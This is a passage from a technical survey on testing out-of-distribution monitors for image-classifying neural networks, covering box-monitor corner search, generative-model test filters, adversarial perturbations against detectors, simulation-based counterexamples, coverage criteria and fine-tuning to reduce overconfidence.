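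Within each of a ReLU network's convex regions, where no neuron switches on or off, the feature vector is $f^l(x)=Ax+b$. The input reaches the corner if

$$\alpha_j\le A_jx+b_j\le\beta_j\quad\text{for every monitored neuron } j.$$

For 40 neurons this gives 80 linear inequalities. Further inequalities keep every ReLU in its current state and every pixel within its permitted range. All these inequalities together define a convex polyhedron, and standard linear programming software can either find a point in it or prove that it is empty.

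The difficulty is the number of regions. In an appendix, Yahiaoui and colleagues show that the inputs mapping into a box form a union of at most $2^{n_b}$ such polyhedra, where $n_b$ is the number of neurons whose range in the box, before the ReLU, includes both negative and positive values. Their result is for a box that limits every neuron in the network. A monitor that reads only one layer doesn't directly limit earlier neurons, so the count must also include every earlier ReLU that can switch on or off. 100 of these allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

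This is a worst case. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite research showing that trained networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Verification software can also rule out many regions at once by calculating bounds that hold for all of them. But counting the regions exactly is NP-hard in general, and a network with few regions for its size can still have too many to check.

The simplest kind of bound, a separate range for each neuron, cannot rule out any corner. The training images reach both margins of every neuron, so any correct range must include both. In the brightness example, each neuron has the range $[0,1]$, which allows all four corners. Only the relation $v_1+v_2=1$ excludes two of them.

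A proof therefore has to use relations between neurons. For example, in a 40-neuron layer, proving that two particular neurons are never high together rules out a quarter of the corners, about 275 billion.

The result also depends on which images $X$ contains. If $X$ contains every possible array of pixels, the proof can fail because an unrealistic image reaches the corner. Restricting $X$ to realistic images requires a formal description of them. One option is a generative model $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. The proof would then have to show that $f^l(G(z))$ stays outside the corner for every permitted $z$, and it would apply only to images that $G$ can produce.

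### Filtering tests with a generative model

Generative models can also filter out unrealistic tests after a search has produced them. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, did this for the test generators DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. Their filter is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They trained it on the same images as the network under test. The VAE outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, and the filter uses these to calculate how probable the original image is. Images unlike the training data tend to get a low probability.

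To set a threshold, Dola and colleagues used a second collection of images that they considered invalid: clothing for a digit classifier, and small colour photographs for a classifier of house numbers. They chose the threshold with the highest F-measure,

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. A high value means that the filter seldom rejects valid images or accepts invalid ones.

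The filter classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid on average, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic. The share varied greatly with the method and the network. More than 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it covered part of a digit with a small patch, but fewer than 1% were when it altered random squares.

Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Both filters separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99, but their results differed on the digits that DLFuzz had altered. The VAE classified between 36% and 46% of these tests as invalid for three networks and fewer than 1% for a fourth, while PixelCNN++ classified all of them as invalid for all four. A filter's success on clothing is therefore weak evidence that it can identify invalid altered digits,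 and the 42% figure depends on the choice of filter.

They also added the VAE's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, so that the search would favour valid images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, and it cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. A corner search could add the same term to its loss. But this comparison used the VAE to decide which tests were valid, so the gains show that the search found more images the VAE accepts, and people might judge those images differently.

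### Using one detector to test another

A filter of this kind is itself an out-of-distribution detector, so using it to test a monitor is circular. The tester is looking for unfamiliar inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts, but the filter removes inputs that look unfamiliar.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | The test stays in. A failure here may be an ordinary error or a weakness that both detectors share. | The filter discards the test, although the monitor may have accepted something it should have rejected. |
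| Monitor rejects | The test stays in and may reveal a false alarm. | The filter discards the test, although it may show that the monitor works. |

Images from empty corners are likely to end up in the top right cell, because they are unlike the training data but the monitor accepts them. A perfect filter would discard every unfamiliar image that the monitor wrongly accepted, so the monitor would appear to have no such failures. If the two detectors have similar weaknesses, their agreement adds little confidence.

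Dola and colleagues suggest testing a network only on inputs that its detector classifies as familiar, but testing the detector on a wider range of inputs. Programmers apply the same principle when they test the code that checks a program's input, by including input that the code should reject.

A tester can still use the filter to decide which images people should look at first. Images that the monitor accepts and the filter rejects are good candidates, since at least one of the two may be wrong about them.

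### What people consider valid

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the network's classes. Validity is therefore different from realism. A heavily edited picture of a dog may look artificial but still be a valid test for an animal classifier, while an ordinary photograph of a car is not. The car photograph is an excellent test for a monitor, though, because the deployed system could easily receive one.

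They asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators, with two people rating each image, and excluded images on which the two disagreed. On average, two VAE filters matched the human ratings 78% of the time, but they did far worse in some cases. On digits altered by DeepXplore, Dola and colleagues' filter agreed with people only 11% of the time. It rejected 65 of the 75 images that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. Many of the altered digits had backgrounds that were not completely black, which people could ignore, but the filter's training data included no such backgrounds.

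On ImageNet, the filters made the opposite mistake and accepted every generated image, including some that people rejected as incoherent patchworks with no recognisable object. The filters had learned textures and other small details from a very varied collection, so they could reconstruct almost any image made of those details.

A valid image can also have a different label from the one the tester expects. Test generators usually give an altered image the same label as the original. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their original class on average. People judged 90% of the images from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those kept their original class. One image that started as a "5" looked like a "1" to the raters, so a network that predicted "1" would have been right. The "1" that became a "4" in the corner search also needs its label checked.

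Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, therefore relied only on the judgments of 364 people. They compared tests from three kinds of generative model, namely VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that detects artificial images. A diffusion model forms an image by gradually removing noise. The table shows their results for the larger of two initial step sizes. A test is usable here if both raters considered it valid and it kept its original class.

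| Images | Generator | Misclassified | Valid | Usable | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| Digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| Digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
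| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Most of the apparent failures, except those among the pizza images, were not usable tests of the classifier. At the 43% rate for diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a tester would need about 235 apparent failures, each with two ratings, to obtain 100 usable ones. Some of the remaining images could still test a monitor, since the monitor should reject an image that belongs to no class. The tester would then have to ask the raters whether the system's camera could plausibly have taken such a picture, a question neither study included.

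Generative models could also help with the corner search. Cheng and colleagues changed pixels directly, but a tester could instead change the generator's input $z$ until the features of $G(z)$ fall in the corner. The resulting images would probably look more natural. However, a generator trained only on the network's own training images will mostly produce images like them and may rarely reach an empty corner. Maryam and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a much broader collection of images, and fine-tuned it for each task. Such a generator has a better chance of producing recognisable images of kinds missing from the network's training data.

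## What other searches find failures that a monitor misses?

Corner search starts from a feature vector that the monitor accepts and then has to find an image that produces it. A tester can also start from an existing image, a simulated scene or a written description of what an image should show. These searches never run into unreachable corners, because every candidate is already an input, but they need another way to find one that the monitor accepts and the network gets wrong.

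### Altering an image to change the monitor's score

Researchers who evaluate image detectors often make small changes to a test image, chosen to shift the detector's score as far as possible. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define two directions for such changes. Let $g(x)$ be a score that rises as an image looks less familiar, so that the monitor accepts $x$ when $g(x)\le\tau$. A change $\delta$ must satisfy one of these conditions:

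$$\text{unfamiliar } x:\quad g(x+\delta)\le\tau, \qquad\qquad \text{familiar } x:\quad g(x+\delta)>\tau.$$

In both cases, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel value's range.

The first direction produces missed failures. A picture of a shirt still shows a shirt after a 3% change, so a digit classifier's monitor should still reject it. The second direction produces false alarms. Testers need both because a developer could defend against either one alone by moving the monitor's threshold.

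Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each on six collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the six collections, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
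| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on an extra collection of unfamiliar images. It does very well on unaltered images. Once images were altered, though, the detector nearly always rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 image. ATOM also alters the extra images during training, which helps when unfamiliar images are altered to look familiar, but hardly at all when familiar images are altered to look unfamiliar. ATD trains a separate detector on the features of a classifier that already resists alterations.

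HALO alters both kinds of image during training. If $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $U$ gives every class the same probability, the main parts of its loss are

$$\text{familiar:}\quad \text{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\text{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big),$$

$$\text{unfamiliar:}\quad \text{KL}\big(f(x),U\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\text{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

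KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term on each line rewards the right output for the unaltered image, and the second penalises any large shift in the output when the image is altered within the budget. Another term, called the "helper", limits the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In a two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that training on only one of the two kinds of altered data left the detector vulnerable to the other.

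HALO's AUROC on unaltered images is still about five points lower than that of outlier exposure. HALO also performs much worse on harder problems. When CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset and both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were altered, no method scored above 50%.

### Smoothing the score

HALO requires developers to retrain the network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the network alone and change how the monitor computes its score. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of each image, adds random noise to them and scores every copy with an existing detector. It then takes the median score, $S_{\text{med}}$, and the median distance of the scores from that median, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which shows how unstable the score is. Here a high score means familiar. The final score is

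$$S=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

where $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of familiar validation images exceed. With $\lambda=0.05$, the setting in most of their experiments, an instability of 0.05 doubles the part of the score above $S_{95}$, and an instability of 0.01 multiplies it by six. Stoica and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to have less stable scores and so to gain less.

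Under this formula, the final score exceeds $S_{95}$ exactly when the median does, so a monitor with its threshold at $S_{95}$ makes the same decisions with or without the stability bonus. A tester looking for missed failures at that threshold can therefore study the median alone. The bonus can only change decisions at stricter thresholds.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, altering unfamiliar images cut the AUROC of the best base detector to 17.9%. With ROSS, the AUROC was 58.8%, but the monitor would still accept 82% of the altered images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. ROSS gave similar results whether familiar or unfamiliar images were altered. PRO, an earlier method that perturbs each image to lower the network's confidence before scoring it, had an AUROC of 72.4% when familiar images were altered but 47.6% when unfamiliar ones were, at a budget of 4/255.

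More noise makes the monitor harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. With another base detector, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images and 18.9% when the unfamiliar images were altered within the 8/255 budget. Ten times as much noise gave 58.8% and 50.5%, so the monitor became hard to fool mainly because it could barely tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

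In these tests, Stoica and colleagues chose the changes to fool the base detector, not ROSS. They also ran a small test aimed at ROSS, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and it did slightly less damage. This is somewhat reassuring, but one small test can't rule out a more effective search.

### Adapting the search to the monitor

A search aimed at the wrong target can make a monitor look far better than it is. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied a monitor that makes six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur. It gives the image a high score if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence barely changes.

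They first altered CIFAR-10 images with the sole aim of making the network misclassify them. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the consistency score separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.80, averaged over 14 networks. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.11, because the changes made the networks very confident in the wrong class.

On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh then ran a search that also favoured predictions stable under the six mild changes. The table shows the results as they gave stability more weight.

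| Budget | Weight on stability | Predictions changed | Monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, the monitor rated altered images as more trustworthy than unaltered ones, but the network got few of them wrong. Of 1,000 altered images at the smaller budget, at most about 60 could be failures that the monitor missed, compared with up to 700 at the middle weight. The middle weight may therefore be the most productive for a tester, even though the monitor's AUROC is much better there than at the highest weight.

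The AUROC doesn't show whether the search found failures that the monitor misses, because it compares all altered images with all unaltered ones, whether or not the network's predictions are wrong. At the highest weight and the smaller budget, the score still tended to rank wrong predictions below right ones among the altered images, with an AUROC of 0.86 for that comparison. To count missed failures, a tester has to fix a threshold and count the images that the monitor accepts and the network gets wrong. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of adapted search and do not claim that the monitor is robust.

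Altered images of familiar objects can also reveal failures that a monitor misses. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) argue that a monitor should accept such images, since an altered horse is still a horse. They trained a detector to do so and tested it on unaltered images and under five kinds of alteration, more than most such studies use. But if the network calls the altered horse a ship, the monitor has missed a failure by accepting the image, while the usual detection score counts the acceptance as a success. Finding these failures requires measuring both detection scores and classification accuracy on the same altered images.

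An ordinary box monitor gives no score to guide a search, but a tester could measure how far the neuron values lie outside the nearest box of the predicted class, as the second version of Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring does. That distance falls to zero as soon as the feature vector enters a box, so the search stops at the first accepted point it finds instead of continuing towards a corner. The distance from that point to the nearest training vectors then helps to identify why the monitor accepted the image. A large distance means that the feature vector lies in an empty part of the box, while a small one means that an unfamiliar input has produced familiar features, as in the experiments of Sabour and colleagues.

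### Simulation and counterexamples

A tester who alters images assumes that the true label stays the same. In a simulator, the tester can check the outcome directly. If a simulated car leaves its lane, the tester knows that something went wrong without having to label the camera image.

Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, use such outcomes to learn a monitor for a black-box system, one whose internal workings the tester does not need to see. The monitor predicts whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can operate safely. In outline, the method works as follows:

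1. Run the system in simulated scenes and record what a monitor could observe, along with whether the system stayed safe.
2. Learn a monitor from these records.
3. Test the monitor on further scenes and look for ones it wrongly accepts.
4. Add these counterexamples to the records, learn a new monitor and repeat.

The third step is a conformance test, which checks whether the monitor's verdicts match the system's behavior. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for testing whether a whole system meets explicit requirements. According to the paper, failures often come from unsafe interactions between components, or from a series of decisions that each look plausible, rather than from a single wrong prediction.

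The failures counted in a simulator therefore differ from the missed failures defined earlier. If the network misreads a speed sign while the car is stuck in traffic, the prediction is wrong but the car may stay safe. The car may also crash after a series of small steering errors, none of which would count as a failure on its own.

The loop needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose the tester draws scenes at random and none of $n$ new scenes is both accepted and unsafe. Then, with confidence $1-\alpha$, the true rate of such scenes is below about

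$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of missed failures is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random scenes with no missed failures. But the loop may test many monitors, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. For up to ten rounds, the tester can divide the 5% total error equally, giving $\alpha=0.005$ per round, which raises the requirement to about 5,300 new scenes per round. The bound holds only if the scenes are drawn at random from the simulator. A search directed toward failures will usually find them faster, but finding none doesn't give an upper bound on their rate.

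A monitor that rejects every scene would also pass this test, so the tester has to count false alarms as well.

The same loop could refine a box monitor. Wu and colleagues' monitor has a second set of boxes that marks where the network made mistakes in training. A developer could add each counterexample to that set, so that the monitor labels similar inputs "uncertain". This should work well for counterexamples in empty space, but it would not help with unfamiliar scenes whose features match those of ordinary ones, because the new box would flag both.

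A monitor trained on real camera images may also reject most simulated scenes because of how the simulator draws them. The search would then find few missed failures for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Generating images from written requirements

Testers can also get a label in advance by deciding what an image should show before generating it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements of the form "if the image meets this condition, the network shall respond in this way". One example, based on the Virginia driving code, is that if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the network shall not accelerate.

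The method first labels the training images with terms such as "in the same lane" and selects those that meet the condition. It then fine-tunes Flux, a large text-to-image diffusion model, on the selected images and prompts it for new images that meet the same condition. The second half of the requirement is the test, so any output that would make the car accelerate is a failure, whatever the exact distance to the vehicle ahead.

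Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements for a digit classifier, a network that detects eyeglasses in portraits, and a driving network. They generated 1,000 images for each requirement and repeated the experiment ten times. According to automatic checks, 92% of the images met their conditions. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

Faulty tests caused some of these failures. Where more than 10% of the tests failed, the researchers inspected 30 failures by eye. One requirement was that the car shall accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 metres ahead. All 30 inspected images showed a vehicle closer than that, so these were not network errors.

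Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5% throughout, but they divide by all the generated tests, including those the network passed. For the green-light requirement they report a rate of 11.3%, although every failure they inspected was false. A tester deciding which failures to investigate needs to know what share of the failures are false. Mozumder and colleagues traced the false failures to training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. After they removed those images and fine-tuned the generator again, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that test was also invalid.

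Other failures were more informative. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, mostly when the light was far down the road. A developer could retrain the network or specify in the requirement how close the light must be. In a separate study, three ImageNet classifiers all misclassified some images of insects, often because the insect was sitting on a flower and the classifiers named the flower.

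Mozumder and colleagues did not test a monitor, but a tester could add that step by passing every failing image through the monitor and keeping those it accepts. Because the generator learns from the network's own training images, many of these failures will probably be ordinary errors on familiar inputs. However, several requirements describe rare combinations of features, such as eyeglasses and a moustache on the same person, which might produce rare combinations of neuron values. The tester could check this by recording which part of the box each image falls in.

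A requirement can also apply to the monitor itself, such as that it shall reject any image in which the road is under water. This reverses the usual test, since accepting the image is now the failure. But the training data may contain no flooded roads for fine-tuning the generator. Mozumder and colleagues also tried prompting Flux without fine-tuning. Their images for the 10-metre requirement scored 0.149 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, compared with 0.036 after fine-tuning (lower is better). A monitor might reject such images because of their style, which would leave its response to flooding untested. Photographs of floods from another source would avoid this problem if they resembled the car's own camera images.

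### Images with more than one reasonable label

All of these methods assume that an image has one correct label or none. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) test monitors (which they call supervisors) on images that people could reasonably assign to more than one class, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Their generator, AmbiGuess, searches an autoencoder's compressed image space for points between classes.

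They found that the monitors best at flagging ambiguous images were worse at flagging invalid, unfamiliar or deliberately altered ones, and vice versa. A plausible reason is that an ambiguous digit is made of familiar strokes and may lie close to training images of both classes it resembles, so a monitor that measures distance from the training data is unlikely to reject it. Softmax confidence may do better on ambiguous digits if the network splits its probability between the two classes.

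Ambiguous images also make a missed failure harder to define. If half of readers see a digit as 4 and half see it as 9, a prediction of 4 is not clearly wrong, but 99% confidence is too high because only half the readers agree. For these images, a tester can compare the network's probabilities with the share of readers who chose each digit instead of counting errors. A box monitor that accepts such an image may be working as designed, and the system would need a second monitor to detect the ambiguity.

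### Why coverage does not find missed failures by itself

Coverage criteria measure how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software they have an obvious use: if no test runs a line of code, no test can reveal a fault in it. Neuron coverage transfers the idea to networks by counting the neurons that at least one test activates. For a test set $T$, a threshold $t$ and a layer of $d$ neurons,

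$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{\#\{\,j:\ f^l_j(x)>t\ \text{for some } x\in T\,\}}{d}.$$

Two images can fully cover a 40-neuron layer if one activates the first 20 neurons and the other activates the rest. A stricter version might require tests to reach both the lower and upper margins of every neuron. In the box monitor of the corner search, the training images reach both margins by definition, so coverage is 100% before testing begins, even though almost all of the 1.1 trillion corners are empty.

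Combinatorial testing checks several neurons together. With 40 neurons there are 780 pairs, and each pair can be low–low, low–high, high–low or high–high, which makes 3,120 combinations. A known result in combinatorics shows that nine well-chosen corners contain all of them, so full coverage of pairs could leave over a trillion corners untested.

Pairs of neurons are more useful as a guide to what is missing from the training data, such as two neurons that never had high values together. If the monitor accepts an image that gives both neurons high values, the tester has found an input with a combination missing from the training data and can describe that combination simply.

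Searching for coverage can also lead away from missed failures, because coverage criteria favor tests that make the network do something new, and a monitor may reject those tests for the same reason. In its exact-match form, the activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues rejects every image whose activation pattern did not occur in the training data, so none of these images can be a missed failure, however much they raise pattern coverage. A box monitor likewise rejects any test that pushes a neuron beyond its recorded range. A coverage search for missed failures should therefore count only the images that the monitor accepts.

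Reaching a new region still doesn't show whether the network's prediction there is right. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists suitable coverage metrics for machine learning as an open challenge, and attributes the difficulty to the lack of a useful model of how faults arise. Five years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still considers neural coverage weak evidence that a whole system is safe. It favours describing scenes by their objects, events and relations, so that coverage refers to situations people can recognise. Similarly, Mozumder and colleagues suggest that if the generated images reveal no failures, covering the generator's inputs systematically would at least show how thoroughly the tests had explored a requirement.

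### The searches compared

The table shows which missed failures each search is best suited to find. These judgements are based on how the methods work, because none of the studies above compared all of them on the same monitor.

| Search | Starts from | What guides it | Source of the label | Missed failures it is likely to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner search | Empty corners of a box | Distance from training vectors | A person, once an image reaches the corner | Inputs in empty space, if images can reach it |
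| Altering the monitor's score | An existing image | The monitor's score and, for familiar images, the prediction | The original image | Inputs in empty space; unfamiliar inputs with familiar features |
| Simulation with counterexamples | A simulated scene | Conflicts between the monitor's verdict and the outcome | The simulator's safety check | Any of the three kinds, if they occur in simulation and affect safety |
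| Requirement-based generation | A written condition | The text and matching training images | The requirement, plus a check that the image meets it | Mostly ordinary errors; unfamiliar inputs if the condition describes them |
| Ambiguous images | Points between classes | Closeness to more than one class | Several people's answers | Overconfident predictions near familiar data |
| Coverage-guided testing | Existing or generated images | New neuron values or combinations | The original image or a person | Inputs in empty space, if the search keeps only accepted images |

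## Can the test cases make the network less overconfident?

A tester needs a recognisable image from an empty corner to show that the network is wrong there. Even without one, a developer can train the network to be unsure there, since no training data supports a confident answer. Cheng and colleagues (2022) do this with a fine-tuning algorithm that uses points sampled in feature space, so it needs no new images.

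### The fine-tuning algorithm

The algorithm starts with a trained network, a monitor with one box and a selection of unsupported corners from the search. It then works as follows:

1. Freeze every layer up to and including the monitored one.
2. Run each training image through the frozen layers and store its feature vector with its true label.
3. Sample $\rho$ random points from each selected corner.
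4. Label each sampled point with a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes.
5. Mix these points with the stored training vectors and retrain the upper layers on both.

Freezing the layers keeps the monitor valid because its bounds describe the values that these layers produce. If training changed the layers, the same image would have a different feature vector and the old bounds would no longer fit. The monitor in the paper checks every box whatever class the network predicts, so it makes the same decisions after fine-tuning. A monitor that checks only the boxes of the predicted class, like the one by Henzinger and colleagues, could change its decision on an input if fine-tuning changed the prediction.

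Retraining so little of the network takes little compute, since a linear last layer with 40 monitored neurons and ten classes has only 410 parameters. In the digit experiment, 1,000 corners with 10 points each would add 10,000 examples to the 60,000 training vectors, so one example in seven would have the equal-probability label.

### Why equal labels lead to equal probabilities

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the upper layers minimise

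$$\sum_{(v,y)\in T}-\ln p_y(v)\;+\;\sum_{v\in P}\Big(-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln p_c(v)\Big),$$

where $T$ contains the stored training vectors and $P$ the corner points. The first sum rewards a high probability for the true class. The second rewards a high average log-probability over all the classes, and that average depends only on the product $p_1p_2\cdots p_K$. When positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are all equal. The loss on a corner point is therefore lowest when every class has probability $1/K$.

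For ten classes, the minimum loss is $\ln 10\approx2.30$. If the network assigns a point 91% probability for one class and 1% for each of the others, the loss is 4.15. The derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k-1/K$, which is 0.81 for the 91% class and $-0.09$ for each of the others, so gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the rest.

Some methods, such as HALO, instead minimise the divergence $\text{KL}(p,U)$ from equal probabilities. This loss has the same minimum as cross-entropy but a much weaker gradient where the network is most overconfident. At 99.9% confidence, its derivative with respect to the top score is about 0.009, compared with 0.899 for cross-entropy.

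### Results on digits

Before fine-tuning, the digit classifier gave high confidence to points from many of the corners. Cheng and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, confidence at these points was about 1/10, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the 60,000 training images, or about 60 more errors, and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the 10,000 test images, or four fewer errors. The test difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

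A network can become less confident on ordinary digits without losing accuracy. Suppose the winning score leads each of the nine others by 10 points, for a confidence of 99.96%. Dividing every score by 100 reduces the lead to 0.1 points and the confidence to 10.9%, but the same class still wins. A network that did this for every input would keep its accuracy and have low confidence in every corner, but its confidence would be useless as a warning. Including the training vectors in the loss discourages this outcome. Anyone who repeats the experiment should still record confidence on ordinary test images, which the paper does not report.

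### A linear last layer can move the problem

Since the monitor reads the penultimate layer, fine-tuning can adjust only one linear layer. The earlier example with two neurons and three classes shows what can go wrong. The last layer below gives equal probabilities in the high–high corner and almost the same confidence as before at the training vectors:

$$z_A=\tfrac{25}{12}v_1-\tfrac34v_2,\qquad z_B=-\tfrac34v_1+\tfrac{25}{12}v_2,\qquad z_C=\tfrac{16}{3}.$$

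| Feature vector | Training data nearby? | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | yes, class A | A, 95.2% | A, 95.3% |
| (0, 4) | yes, class B | B, 95.2% | B, 95.3% |
| (2.5, 2.5) | yes, class C | C, 78.7% | C, 78.7% |
| (4, 4) | no | C, 98.7% | all equal, 33.3% |
| (0, 0) | no | A or B, 48.8% | C, 99.0% |

The network is now overconfident in the opposite corner, (0, 0), where it used to be unsure. Other weights would not avoid this, because class C's lead over A changes at a constant rate along the diagonal. The lead is zero at (4, 4) and must be positive at class C's training vector, (2.5, 2.5), for the network to classify that vector correctly. At (0, 0), the lead is therefore 2.67 times as large as at the training vector. If the developer also requires equal probabilities at (0, 0), the lead must be zero at both ends of the diagonal, and therefore at the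 training vector too.

Forty neurons leave more room, but there is a similar limit. Let $g$ be the gap between two scores and $g_{\text{rms}}$ its root-mean-square size over the outermost points of all $2^{40}$ corners. The gap is a constant plus one term per neuron, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, everywhere in the box,

$$|g(v)|\le\sqrt{41}\;g_{\text{rms}}\approx6.4\,g_{\text{rms}}.$$

If the typical gap at the corners is 0.2 points, the probabilities there are nearly equal, and no digit can have a confidence above 29% anywhere in the box. A thousand corners drawn at random from the whole box would give a somewhat looser limit.

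This makes the reported result puzzling. If confidence was about 1/10 at all the sampled points, either the selected corners were close together, or the network became much less confident on ordinary digits, or the retrained part had more than one layer. The first explanation is plausible if the software listed the corners in order.

A developer could avoid the limit by adding a hidden ReLU layer above the monitored one. The network could then have high confidence in the middle of the diagonal and low confidence at both ends. The monitor would remain valid because the layers below the new one would not change.

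### The monitor still accepts these inputs

An input whose feature vector lies in an empty corner of the box still passes the box check after fine-tuning. The network outputs whichever class has the largest probability, even if that probability is only 10.1%. If that class is wrong, the input is still a missed failure.

Fine-tuning therefore helps only if another part of the system reads the confidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that a confidence close to $1/K$ can now serve as a sign of an out-of-distribution input near the unsupported corners. The combined monitor is

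$$\text{accept } x \iff f^l(x)\in R\ \text{ and }\ \max_c p_c(x)\ge t.$$

A softmax threshold alone is a weak monitor, and fine-tuning is meant to strengthen it where the box check is weak. With ten classes, $t=0.5$ would reject every point whose confidence fell to about 1/10. With two classes, equal probabilities give 50% confidence, so the threshold would have to be higher. The threshold also adds false alarms. If the box check rejects 1% of ordinary inputs and the threshold rejects 2%, the combined monitor rejects up to 3%.

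### Measurements that would settle more

Cheng and colleagues evaluated their work on digits and traffic signs, according to the abstract of the conference version, but their preprint gives fine-tuning results only for digits. It describes the drop in confidence for the corners used in fine-tuning but gives no results for held-out corners or natural out-of-distribution images. It also reports no repeated runs.

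The most important test is on corners left out of training, because the developer wants low confidence in a trillion corners but can train on only a few thousand. A tester could fine-tune the network on one random set of corners, then measure its confidence on another set and on points from empty cells elsewhere in the box. Testing on pictures of clothing would show whether the effect extends to real images. The images that gradient descent pushed into corners would test this more directly, because the tester knows where their feature vectors lie.

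The experiment also needs a control, which could be another copy of the network trained on the same number of random points in the box, each labeled with equal probabilities for all classes. If this copy did as well on held-out corners and natural images as the one trained on distant corners, the search for those corners would have added nothing to the repair.

### Outliers from other sources

Other methods also teach a network to be unsure about examples outside its classes, but most change the features too. Outlier exposure (2019), one of the methods in the HALO comparison, needs an outside collection of images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *VOS* that the collection must be very diverse and that developers must remove any images from the network's own classes.

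VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, creates its outliers in feature space instead. Like the Mahalanobis monitor, it models each class's feature vectors with a normal distribution. It samples points from these distributions at the penultimate layer and keeps only those with very low likelihood. The network then learns to separate these points from real ones by their energy,

$$E(v)=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c(v)},$$

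which should be negative for familiar vectors and positive for outliers. The whole network trains at the same time, so the feature vectors move and the method keeps re-estimating the distributions.

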